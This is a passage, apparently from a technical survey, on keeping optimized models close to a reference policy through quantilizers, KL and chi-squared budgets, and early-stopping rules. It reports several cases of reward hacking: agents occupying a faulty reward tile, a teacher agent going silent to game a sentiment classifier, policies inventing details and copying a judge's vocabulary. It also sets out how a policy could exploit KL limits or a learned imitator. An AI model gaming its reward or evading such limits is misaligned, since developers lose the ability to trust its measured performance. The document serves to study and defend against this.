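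One remedy is to treat an entire plan as a single option, so that the factor applies once. Designers then have to check whether many of the highest-scoring plans exploit the same fault. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an environment in which an agent can reach a faulty state with a very high reward by many routes. A random draw from the highest-scoring plans will mostly choose between routes to that state. A coding agent with hundreds of ways to tamper with the same test would have the same problem.

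Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control is a more thorough answer. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries an unknown, non-negative penalty. All the designers know is that the reference policy's average penalty is at most 1. Kosoy proved that the policy with the best guarantee maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy reward}] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_{\pi_0}(s)}$$

where Z(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and η converts penalties into units of reward. Here η has the role of k and the largest ratio has the role of 1/q. The ratio compares total time in each state, so it doesn't multiply at every step. With geometric discounting, the agent can also choose its actions (partly at random) from its current state alone, and a computer can find a suitable policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the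 problem.

The method requires a full model of the environment in advance, which is realistic for a small simulation but not for an assistant with internet access. It also assigns penalties to states, so it accounts for individually harmless steps that add up to harm only if the state records the earlier steps.

### Hidden benefits as well as hidden losses

The proof assumes that everything the proxy omits is harmful. Suppose the assistant's less popular answers often tell people to discuss the plan with their family, which prevents many bad decisions, a benefit the reward model doesn't measure. The quantilizer discards those answers. If their hidden benefits offset severe hidden harms among the popular answers, the hidden effects could average zero under the reference policy, yet the quantilizer could still do enormous damage. Carey showed that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large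 in both directions, no q below 1 provides any guarantee, and the only safe policy is to imitate the reference policy exactly.

If developers know about a benefit, they can watch for it to disappear, then switch the system off and add the benefit to the proxy. They can't do this for benefits nobody has noticed. A limit on mean squared error gives stronger protection because it covers both overestimates and underestimates, which is why the √(ε²/q) bound still holds when Carey's fails. But a rare, enormous effect can account for most of the mean squared error without appearing in a sample.

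### Tasks far beyond ordinary behaviour

If ordinary behaviour solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 100,000. Solving it reliably requires a q of around one in a million, which raises the ceiling on hidden loss a millionfold. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues on these grounds that quantilizing adds little to an ordinary generative model, because a model that imitates people is equally unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry, and filtering its outputs makes both more likely.

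This objection is strongest when dangerous plans are about as common in the base distribution as brilliant ones, but dangerous plans may be much rarer. A quantilizer that picks the best human plan in a million can reliably cause a catastrophe only if people would cause one with a probability of at least about one in a million, which is a reasonable safeguard for many tasks. A reply to the post also points out that quantilizers should be compared with systems that optimize without any base distribution, and that quantilizers were meant for tasks that don't need much filtering.

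Another problem raised in the post is the amount of computation, because keeping a tenth as many options takes about ten times as many samples. The extra samples add little even with a perfect reward. In a model with normally distributed rewards, *From Curiosity to Caution* gives an upper bound of √(2 log N) standard deviations on the gain from choosing among N samples, which is 2.1 for ten samples and 3.7 for a thousand. Going from ten to a thousand also raises the ceiling on hidden loss a hundredfold. Developers could train a second model on the selected outputs to avoid repeating the sampling. If they then used that model as the next base distribution and quantilized again, the ceilings would multiply, so two rounds at q = 0.1 would allow up to a hundred times the original hidden loss.

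### Experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* compared a quantilizer with two standard learning methods on a small grid. One faulty tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, up to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The quantilizer explored the grid, picked a tile at random from those whose displayed reward exceeded a threshold, and stayed on it. The researchers ran each method 100 times for a million steps.

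Q-learning learns the value of each action and nearly always takes the best one. With four goal tiles, it earned an average displayed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. Softmax Q-learning, which adds randomness to every action, earned a true reward of 0.11. The quantilizer earned a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold, and a displayed reward about as high as Q-learning's. Its results varied widely between runs because a run that picked the faulty tile stayed there. The quantilizer did better because it drew evenly from distinct high-reward tiles; randomness during learning was not enough to avoid the fault.

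The results with a single goal tile are harder to interpret because the implementation evidently didn't draw evenly between the goal and the faulty tile. An even draw should give a true reward of about 0.45 at all three thresholds tested, but the quantilizer earned 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. The paper's theory depends on good options being plentiful. If at most 0.1% of states are faulty and high-reward states are common, the quantilizer's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06.

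The closest experiments with language models test methods related to the quantilizer. Huang and colleagues tested a rule that, like a quantilizer, discards answers below a threshold score, but makes the remaining answers more likely the further they score above it. On GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-n again rose and then fell, while accuracy under the new rule kept rising or levelled off, because a separate setting limits how much more likely any answer can become. Developers still have to choose that setting well, and the best value depends on the reward model's unknown error.

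Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues also studied, is a random choice weighted towards high scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, with 75 candidate actions and a verifier that predicted their results. When the verifier's predictions understated the robot's response to commands, always taking the top-scoring candidate completed 48.7% of tasks safely and broke safety limits in 7.8%. With the best soft setting for this error, those figures were 53.0% and 5.2%. With random noise in the predictions, safe completions rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting was best for every kind of error, so an operator who didn't know how the verifier was failing would probably see smaller gains.

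## KL budgets: limiting how far training may move a model

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each output can become than it was under the reference policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights in many small steps and doesn't give developers this direct control over single outputs, so they usually limit the KL divergence from the reference policy instead. A KL penalty reduces the reward as divergence grows, while a KL budget sets a maximum divergence. The difference matters most when the proxy reward improves, because a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty but doesn't change the maximum.

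### A price and a ceiling

Under a penalty, the developer trains the policy π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here r is the proxy reward and the coefficient λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. Under a budget, the developer maximizes expected reward with no penalty, but only among policies whose KL divergence is at most K.

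To find the best policy under a penalty, consider moving a little probability to output y. This adds r(y) to the expected reward and λ(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) to the penalty, per unit of probability moved. At the optimum the difference between the two is the same for every output, since otherwise it would still pay to move probability from one output to another. Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

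where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the full derivation. If one answer to the café question scores two points more than another, its odds against the other rise 7.4-fold at λ = 1 and 55-fold at λ = 0.5. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. On that reading, λ sets how far the developer trusts the reward.

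Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a KL budget leads to the same formula as a KL penalty, except that λ is set so that the KL divergence is exactly K nats. A penalty and a budget can therefore produce the same policy for any one reward model. If the developer changes the reward model but keeps the same penalty and budget, the two policies differ.

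### Why a fixed price does not hold optimization fixed

Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying this distribution by e^(r/λ) and completing the square gives

$$e^{-(r-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\; e^{r/\lambda} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-\mu-\sigma^2/\lambda)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This is the same bell curve moved up by σ²/λ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal spread is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so

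$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(\sigma^2/\lambda)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}$$

The divergence between the policies is the same as that between the score distributions, because outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities.

If a new reward model's scores spread 1.5 times as widely and the KL coefficient λ stays the same, the KL divergence rises 2.25-fold. A system that had settled at 6.25 nats would move to 14.1. Better reward models may well have wider spreads, because in the standard recipe the gap between two scores reflects confidence. A reward model that assigns a preference 73% probability scores the answers one point apart, and one that assigns it 82% scores them 1.5 points apart. (Removing random noise from the scores narrows the spread.) With λ fixed, part of the improvement can therefore turn into harder optimization that nobody chose. A developer who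 wants to use the improvement for safety must hold the KL budget constant, which in this example means raising λ by half.

Rescaling the reward model's scores helps. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave the scores a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs, but runs with the same KL coefficient λ and different random seeds still sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they chose a target divergence and used a controller that raised λ when the policy was above the target and lowered it when the policy was below. The target was not a strict limit. The controller could change λ by at most 2% per update, so raising λ by half would take at least 21 updates, and the policy could overshoot in the meantime.

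Developers have usually tuned the coefficient for quality. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, human ratings were best with a coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, the formula would put the optimum for λ = 0.02 at 1,250 nats, far beyond the range where a normal curve could describe the scores. With a coefficient that low, how far the model moves probably depends more on the length of training than on the penalty.

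### What a budget guarantees

Because KL divergence averages the logarithm of each output's change in probability, a budget limits the average change and leaves room for a very large change in one output. Suppose an output has probability p under the reference policy and a under the new one. Treating all other outputs as a single alternative can't increase the divergence, so any policy within the budget satisfies

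$$a\log\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p} \;\le\; K$$

When a is small but much larger than p, the left side is roughly a·log(a/p), an approximation that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

If the reference policy produces a harmful output once in a million attempts, a budget of 6.25 nats, the old turning point in the earlier best-of-n example, lets training raise that output's probability to about one half. A budget of 2.1 nats still allows a probability of 0.19, and reaching one in a hundred takes only 0.08 nats. Methods that limit each output separately are far better at preventing such increases at the same divergence.

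| | Highest probability at 2.1 nats | Highest probability at 6.25 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy within the KL budget | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-n | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 700 |
| Quantilizer | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

The quantilizer's figures follow from its KL divergence. This is exactly log(1/q), because every output the quantilizer keeps becomes 1/q times as likely. At 6.25 nats, 1/q is 518.

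The budget's worst case arises only if the harmful output scores far above everything else. If scores were normally distributed, the top millionth of outputs would together reach a probability of 11% with a budget of 6.25 nats and 0.3% with a budget of 2.1. Lowering the budget would then cut the risk more than thirtyfold, compared with less than threefold in the worst case. The fixed coefficient from the previous example looks worse because, at 14.1 nats, a one-in-a-million output can become certain, which takes only log(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats.

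A KL budget guarantees that an output with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* contrasts this with a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. Under that limit, a system could give a previously impossible output any probability up to the limit.

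Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors always lie within a range of width M, a policy within a KL budget of K nats can raise the average error by at most M√(K/2). The average can't rise by more than M anyway, so the bound is useful only when K is below 2 nats. At 0.02 nats, it limits the increase to a tenth of M.

Developers also need to decide whether the budget applies to each prompt or to the average over prompts. Zhang and colleagues set a limit for every prompt, while Wahi's divergence is an average. An average of 0.14 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million answer certain on one prompt in a hundred, if the model doesn't change on the others.

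### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL limit can fail however tight it is. Their result applies when the proxy rewards of the reference policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, for any KL limit above zero and any target reward, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward at least as high as the target.

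The proof moves a small share of probability, c/t, to outputs that score above t. This raises the average score by about c or more and adds roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(t)) nats of KL divergence, where P(t) is the chance that the reference policy scores above t. If P(t) is 1/t³, moving 1% of the probability to scores above 1,000 raises the average by at least 10 and adds 0.15 nats. Moving one part in 100,000 to scores above a million also raises the average by at least 10, but adds only 0.0003 nats. If P(t) were e^(−t) instead, both changes would add about 10 nats.

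Such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output that exploits the proxy. Its true reward is about the same as before optimization. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart because all the benefit of optimization is lost, but the rare outputs could also do serious harm that the proxy doesn't measure.

The theorem shows that these policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a developer who caps the KL divergence at a moderate value will probably still end up with little true reward. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, a policy loses little proxy reward by giving up answer quality, which frees some of the KL budget for more extreme exploits. They present this as a plausible argument from a toy model.

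They also proved that if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering λ towards zero raises the true reward without limit. This can fail if the two are not independent. In one of their counterexamples, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and errors occur only in answers within one standard deviation of the average. The highest proxy scores then come from mediocre answers with large errors, and selecting for them brings the true reward back to average.

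Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. So heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues instead suggest errors that depend on true quality as the cause. But their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and rewards in other settings, such as trading profits, are known to be heavy-tailed. Clipping a reward removes the tail, but a trading system trained on clipped profits would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

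A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), examines errors that depend on the goal. It finds that when the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising under selection even if the two are correlated. It also constructs a case where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small. Selecting for the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, not just back to its average, and the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. A developer therefore can't judge a reward model's safety from the tails of its error alone.

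### Replacing KL with a stricter measure

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence counts large increases in probability much more heavily:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The χ² divergence is the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's outputs, minus one, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. The two exploits with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats have χ² divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million. The quantilizer has a higher KL divergence, 6.25 nats, but a χ² divergence of only 517. A policy limited to a χ² divergence of 517 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most 2.3%, compared with 50% under a KL budget of 6.25 nats.

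A χ² limit also bounds the rise in the proxy's average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this rise is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. The bound holds even for heavy-tailed errors if their variance is finite. If a better reward model halves the standard deviation, the bound halves at a fixed χ² limit, but a developer who then quadruples the limit returns the bound to its original value.

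*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a χ² penalty to the usual KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty coefficient is λ, the best policy under the combined penalty can make an output at most roughly 1 + R/λ times as likely as the starting model does, whereas a KL penalty alone allows a factor of e^(R/λ). At R/λ = 10, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. The method needs only a one-line change to a common algorithm for training on preference pairs, but the best coefficient depends on quantities the developer can't observe.

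Zhang and colleagues extended Kwa and colleagues' work using Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and, at order 2, log(1 + χ²). They proved that capping a divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for power laws such as the 1/t³ example. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserved the ranking but made extreme scores far more influential. When a stronger reward model scored the results, its scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The same happened at orders 2 and 4 when the extreme proxy scores came from nonsense sequences that fooled an existing reward model. But all the penalties used the same coefficient, and a higher-order divergence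 is never smaller than KL, so some of the stability may reflect a stronger penalty.

As with quantilizers, a stricter measure also blocks rare outputs that are good. Under the χ² limit of 517, a one-in-a-million solution can reach a probability of at most 2.3%. KL limits cause a milder version of this problem. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) observes that staying close to a fixed model hinders training when the task requires a large change, but that training with no constraint often ends in incoherent text. Several groups have nevertheless reported better performance without a KL penalty, according to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026).

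### Reference policies that are learned predictors

The reference policy is usually a model trained to predict human behaviour, and a policy can have a small divergence from that model but a large one from the people it predicts. In the earlier example, an imitator gave a one-in-a-thousand probability to an action that the person would never take. A policy identical to that imitator has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the person.

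*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, shows how an optimizer could exploit this in unfamiliar situations. Their predictor is an idealized Bayesian that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. For any hypothesis about how a person behaves, there is another in which the person behaves identically until some new event occurs and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit all data from before the event equally well. If the second takes Δ more bits to describe, the predictor gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. A policy that switches to maximizing reward after the event therefore uses at most about 0.69Δ nats of the KL budget in total, however long it runs.

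A budget of 6.25 nats covers a difference of nine bits, so a very tight lifetime budget might still prevent the switch. More training data barely helps, because although it makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real model is such a predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a classifier judged the student's replies to be positive. Ordinary KL penalties didn't work because the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a penalty high enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers instead built a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the agent.

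With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. Another language model preferred the original Mixtral's conversations 89% of the time against the 20-nat agent and 85% against the 10-nat agent. A budget of 10 nats allows a behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations to become certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are persistently silent even that often, so the agent's divergence from human behaviour was probably larger than its budget.

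Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget lowered the divergence per token, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A per-token limit is therefore much weaker than it looks for a long-running system. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens has a total budget of 1,000 nats.

Switching to χ² doesn't solve this problem, because the predictor gives the unwanted behaviour too much probability. The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues recommend addresses it in theory. With high probability, it never rates an action as more likely than the person would, so any policy within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. The imitator's requests for help also become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody had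 a practical way to build one when the paper appeared. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble of models, but they are reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible.

### One budget does not fit every method

A developer who has found a safe KL budget for best-of-n can't reuse it for reinforcement learning. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence of best-of-n grew roughly with the logarithm of n, while that of reinforcement learning without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also note that a policy can change in ways that increase its KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the true reward. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when the researchers compared them by proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true reward. But proxy score is a poor basis for a lasting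 cap because its scale can change with every new reward model.

Even for one method, sources disagree about whether the KL divergence alone determines the degree of overoptimization. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward depended only on the divergence reached, regardless of the penalty, but warned that this result could depend on training settings.

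The direction of change matters as well as the distance. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs that are all worthless, one of which the proxy overrates. Moving the policy away from the overrated output reduces the average error, even at a divergence of 0.28 nats, while moving it towards that output increases the error at only 0.013 nats.

Several rounds of training can also move a model further than a single round with the same total budget. Suppose a developer trains a model within 2.1 nats, adopts the result as the new reference policy, and trains again within 2.1 nats. The first round can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 0.19, and the second can make it certain. A single round with all 4.2 nats could raise it only to about 0.35. A developer who wants the cap to hold after the reward model changes therefore has to keep measuring from the original reference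 policy.

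## Stopping training early

A developer can also keep a model near its reference policy by ending training before the model has earned all the proxy reward it could. Training can stop after a set number of steps or at a set distance from the reference policy, measured, for example, by KL divergence. Steps are easier to count, but how far each one moves the model depends on the learning rate, other settings and how long training has already run. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew quadratically with the number of steps when there was no penalty, so stopping halfway would leave it at about a quarter of its final value.

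### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given KL divergence was about the same with or without a KL penalty. A larger penalty only made the policy converge sooner and at a lower divergence, so its effect on the gold score was similar to that of stopping training earlier.

At the same divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score, so a developer who watched only the proxy would wrongly prefer the penalty. The equivalence between stopping early and using a penalty may depend on training settings. The training algorithm also discouraged each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

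When the two methods have the same effect, stopping early saves computation. A stopping point defined by KL divergence also stays the same when the reward model changes, as a KL budget does.

### A rule that stops before true reward can fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The proxy is more accurate when the angle θ between its direction and the true reward's is smaller. At θ = 0, all policies rank the same under both rewards.

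Training that increases the proxy as steeply as possible starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is below 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, for example because the probability of some action has fallen to zero, and training has to turn abruptly and continue along the face. The true reward may fall in this new direction, so it can go from rising steadily to falling without warning, while the proxy continues to rise, but more slowly.

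Suppose the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction. The angle between the path and the true reward's direction is then at most φ + θ, and the true reward can fall only if this exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Developers can observe cos φ, because it is the proxy's gain per unit of distance as a share of its steepest possible gain. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

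$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta \,\lVert R \rVert$$

Here J is the expected proxy reward, η is the policy's position and ‖R‖ is the steepest possible gain. With θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its steepest rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, grids beside a cliff, and randomly generated worlds. They mixed each true reward with a second random reward to make ten proxies of varying accuracy. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of experiments, but it never dropped under the stopping rule. The rule also lost some true reward, on average from 10% in the random worlds to 44% in the cliff grids. The median loss in the random worlds was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the 10% average.

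The rule gives up a lot of true reward because it guards against a drop in every possible true reward within the angle θ, and in about four-fifths of the experiments the actual true reward would not have dropped. Among runs where it did drop, a rough fitted line suggests that stopping early was better than continuing once the drop exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best possible true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

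The perfect record also depends on knowing θ. The researchers knew it because they had constructed both rewards, but a developer would have to estimate the angle from expert judgements or the amount of training data. Training stops too soon but safely if the estimate is too high, while an estimate that is too low can allow as large a drop as having no stopping rule. For a language model, the developer would also have to estimate the policy's position from sampled outputs, which takes a lot of computation and is imprecise.

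### How the rule spends an improvement

A smaller θ lowers the threshold, so training continues longer. In an invented example, the path has four stretches of length 1, at angles of 0°, 40°, 65° and 85° to the proxy's direction. Along these stretches, the proxy rises at 1, 0.77, 0.42 and 0.09 times its steepest rate. At θ = 30° the threshold is 0.5, so training stops after the second stretch. At θ = 20° the threshold is 0.34, so it stops after the third. The table shows the worst-case gain in true reward if training on the new proxy follows the same path.

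| | Training stops after | Worst case if θ = 20° | Worst case if θ is still 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule uses the new θ | Third stretch | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| Developer keeps the old θ or stopping point | Second stretch | 1.44 | 1.21 |

The old proxy guaranteed 1.21. Keeping the old stopping point secures nearly three-quarters of the improvement and loses nothing if the new proxy is no better. In practice, training on a new proxy may follow a different path. Keeping the old θ can then end training at a different point than keeping the old distance, and only the old distance limits how far the model moves.

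Karwowski and colleagues also outline a procedure that uses each improvement in the proxy to optimize further. It trains up to the threshold, obtains better information about the true reward to reduce θ, and resumes training. They prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward if θ shrinks to zero. Developers whose measurements leave out some harm can't reduce θ to zero, though they might believe they had. In the experiments, the true reward tended to peak later with more accurate proxies, but θ explained only about 12% of the variation in when it peaked, so a smaller θ is a weak guide to how much further a particular run can safely go.

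### Signals that don't require the true reward

Waiting for the proxy reward to level off is a poor way to decide when to stop, because training pushes the proxy up directly. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the proxy rose until training ended at step 600. A plateau can also mean that a healthy run has finished learning.

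*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules in a simulation of a shared computing platform. A rule that stopped when training loss levelled off caught 38% of the overoptimizing runs and also stopped 25% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped after two consecutive falls in a separate evaluation caught 99% of the overoptimizing runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. The researchers programmed the simulated evaluation to fall when quality fell, so these figures show how valuable a good signal would be but don't establish that developers have one.

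**A held-out reward model.** The usual candidate for deciding when to stop is a second reward model that training doesn't optimize. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, reproduces a 2022 experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they optimized a policy against one model, the policy's gains stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. This method detects errors peculiar to one half of the data but misses errors that both models share. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, two proxies built on different pretrained models scored answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion about as highly as answers that didn't. The gold models scored the answers that adopted it much lower, so neither proxy could have exposed this error in the other.

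An average score can also hide a specific failure. Policies trained against one of these proxies invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% to 95% before training. Ordinary prompts are rarely about such things, and the average gold score did not collapse. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. A rule to stop when quality falls would not have prevented either change. A developer can instead track how much of the proxy's gain also appears in the held-out score. In the run that peaked at step 370, the share of the proxy's gain missing from the gold score rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

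Fresh human ratings can reveal errors that all the reward models share, if the raters can recognize them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding adversarial prompts and safety tests to held-out human judgements. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that samples from the optimized model reveal bad answers that the proxy overrates, but not good answers that it underrates, because training has made those rare. Raters therefore also need to see outputs that the model now seldom produces.

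**HedgeTune.** For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues choose n with an algorithm called HedgeTune. A developer scores a sample of answers once with both the proxy and the true reward, or with a stronger judge in its place. If t(u) is the true reward of answers at proxy percentile u, best-of-n earns on average

$$\int_0^1 t(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

HedgeTune finds the n at which this stops rising. Suppose true reward equals the percentile up to the 95th and is zero above it. The best choice is n = 4, which yields 0.62, while n = 16 yields 0.39, less than a single draw. If a better reward model is reliable up to the 98th percentile, HedgeTune selects n = 7, which yields 0.74. Staying at n = 4 with the better model yields 0.72. That achieves over four-fifths of the gain and keeps the ceiling on hidden loss at 4 × C instead of 7 × C.

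The sample has to be much larger than n. A thousand scored answers include, on average, one from the top 0.1%, yet best-of-1,000 picks its answer from that group 63% of the time. HedgeTune also assumes that true reward changes direction at most once. In the earlier counterexample, where it changes direction twice, the algorithm could return n = 45, close to the worst choice. Plotting the whole curve from the same scores would show this.

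*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) proposes a newer indicator of reward hacking: the number of a model's answers that are outliers in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model. An answer is an outlier if it lies further from the reference policy's answers than about 99% of those answers do. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers. The measure should work less well for exploits that were already common before training, such as mild flattery, and it may flag good answers of an unfamiliar kind.

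*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a case study of the policy's internal activations for eight overoptimized and eight normal answers. The activations differed clearly between the two groups, but activations for the same answer also changed between training steps, so a shift alone doesn't indicate overoptimization.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. A language-model agent that read the training logs, without being told about the bias, located the start of reward hacking to within 20 steps on average over six runs. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The agent compares early outputs with later ones, so it can find the start only after hacking is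 under way, which makes it more useful for choosing a saved version to return to than for giving early warning.

All these signals become less reliable if training optimizes them. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, one version of training penalized answers that the main proxy scored much higher than a second reward model did. Slightly more answers than expected then landed just below the threshold that triggered a check.

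### Deciding before training or during it

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) could help developers set a stopping step in advance, because it predicts the step at which at least half of a coding model's outputs exploit a loophole. The researchers fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its estimates of the typical onset were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same plan. The simulator also gives a more cautious estimate, the step by which a fifth of runs will have reached the 50% threshold. One run in five is still a high failure rate, and a threshold of half of all outputs is late for anyone worried about rare harm. The method also covers only exploits that developers can already detect.

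Without a forecast like this, capping training at a fixed step is crude. In the experiments with biased judges, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the task and the bias, and in two further settings it never appeared. A cap at step 60 would have prevented all of the hacking but lost most of the useful training in some runs. In the *EvalStop* simulation, stopping every run at a fixed point cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs.

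Waiting until the run to decide when to stop gives a team more information, but the team can see the score still rising, while any harm is in things it measures late or not at all, as with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Relaxing a stopping rule slightly can also make it almost useless. Requiring two consecutive falls stopped 93 of the 200 simulated jobs, whereas requiring four, which means waiting for only two more evaluations, stopped at most two.

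Developers can avoid some of this by fixing the stopping rule in advance and letting the run's results determine the step at which training stops. They would specify the held-out measure, how many falls in it end training, and a maximum KL divergence, and would save earlier versions so they can return to the best one. Karwowski and colleagues' rule works this way, because the developer chooses θ beforehand. However, someone who wants to continue can always argue that θ is smaller than the team assumed, and a rising proxy score can't disprove this.

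## Whether the cap should rise as the reward improves

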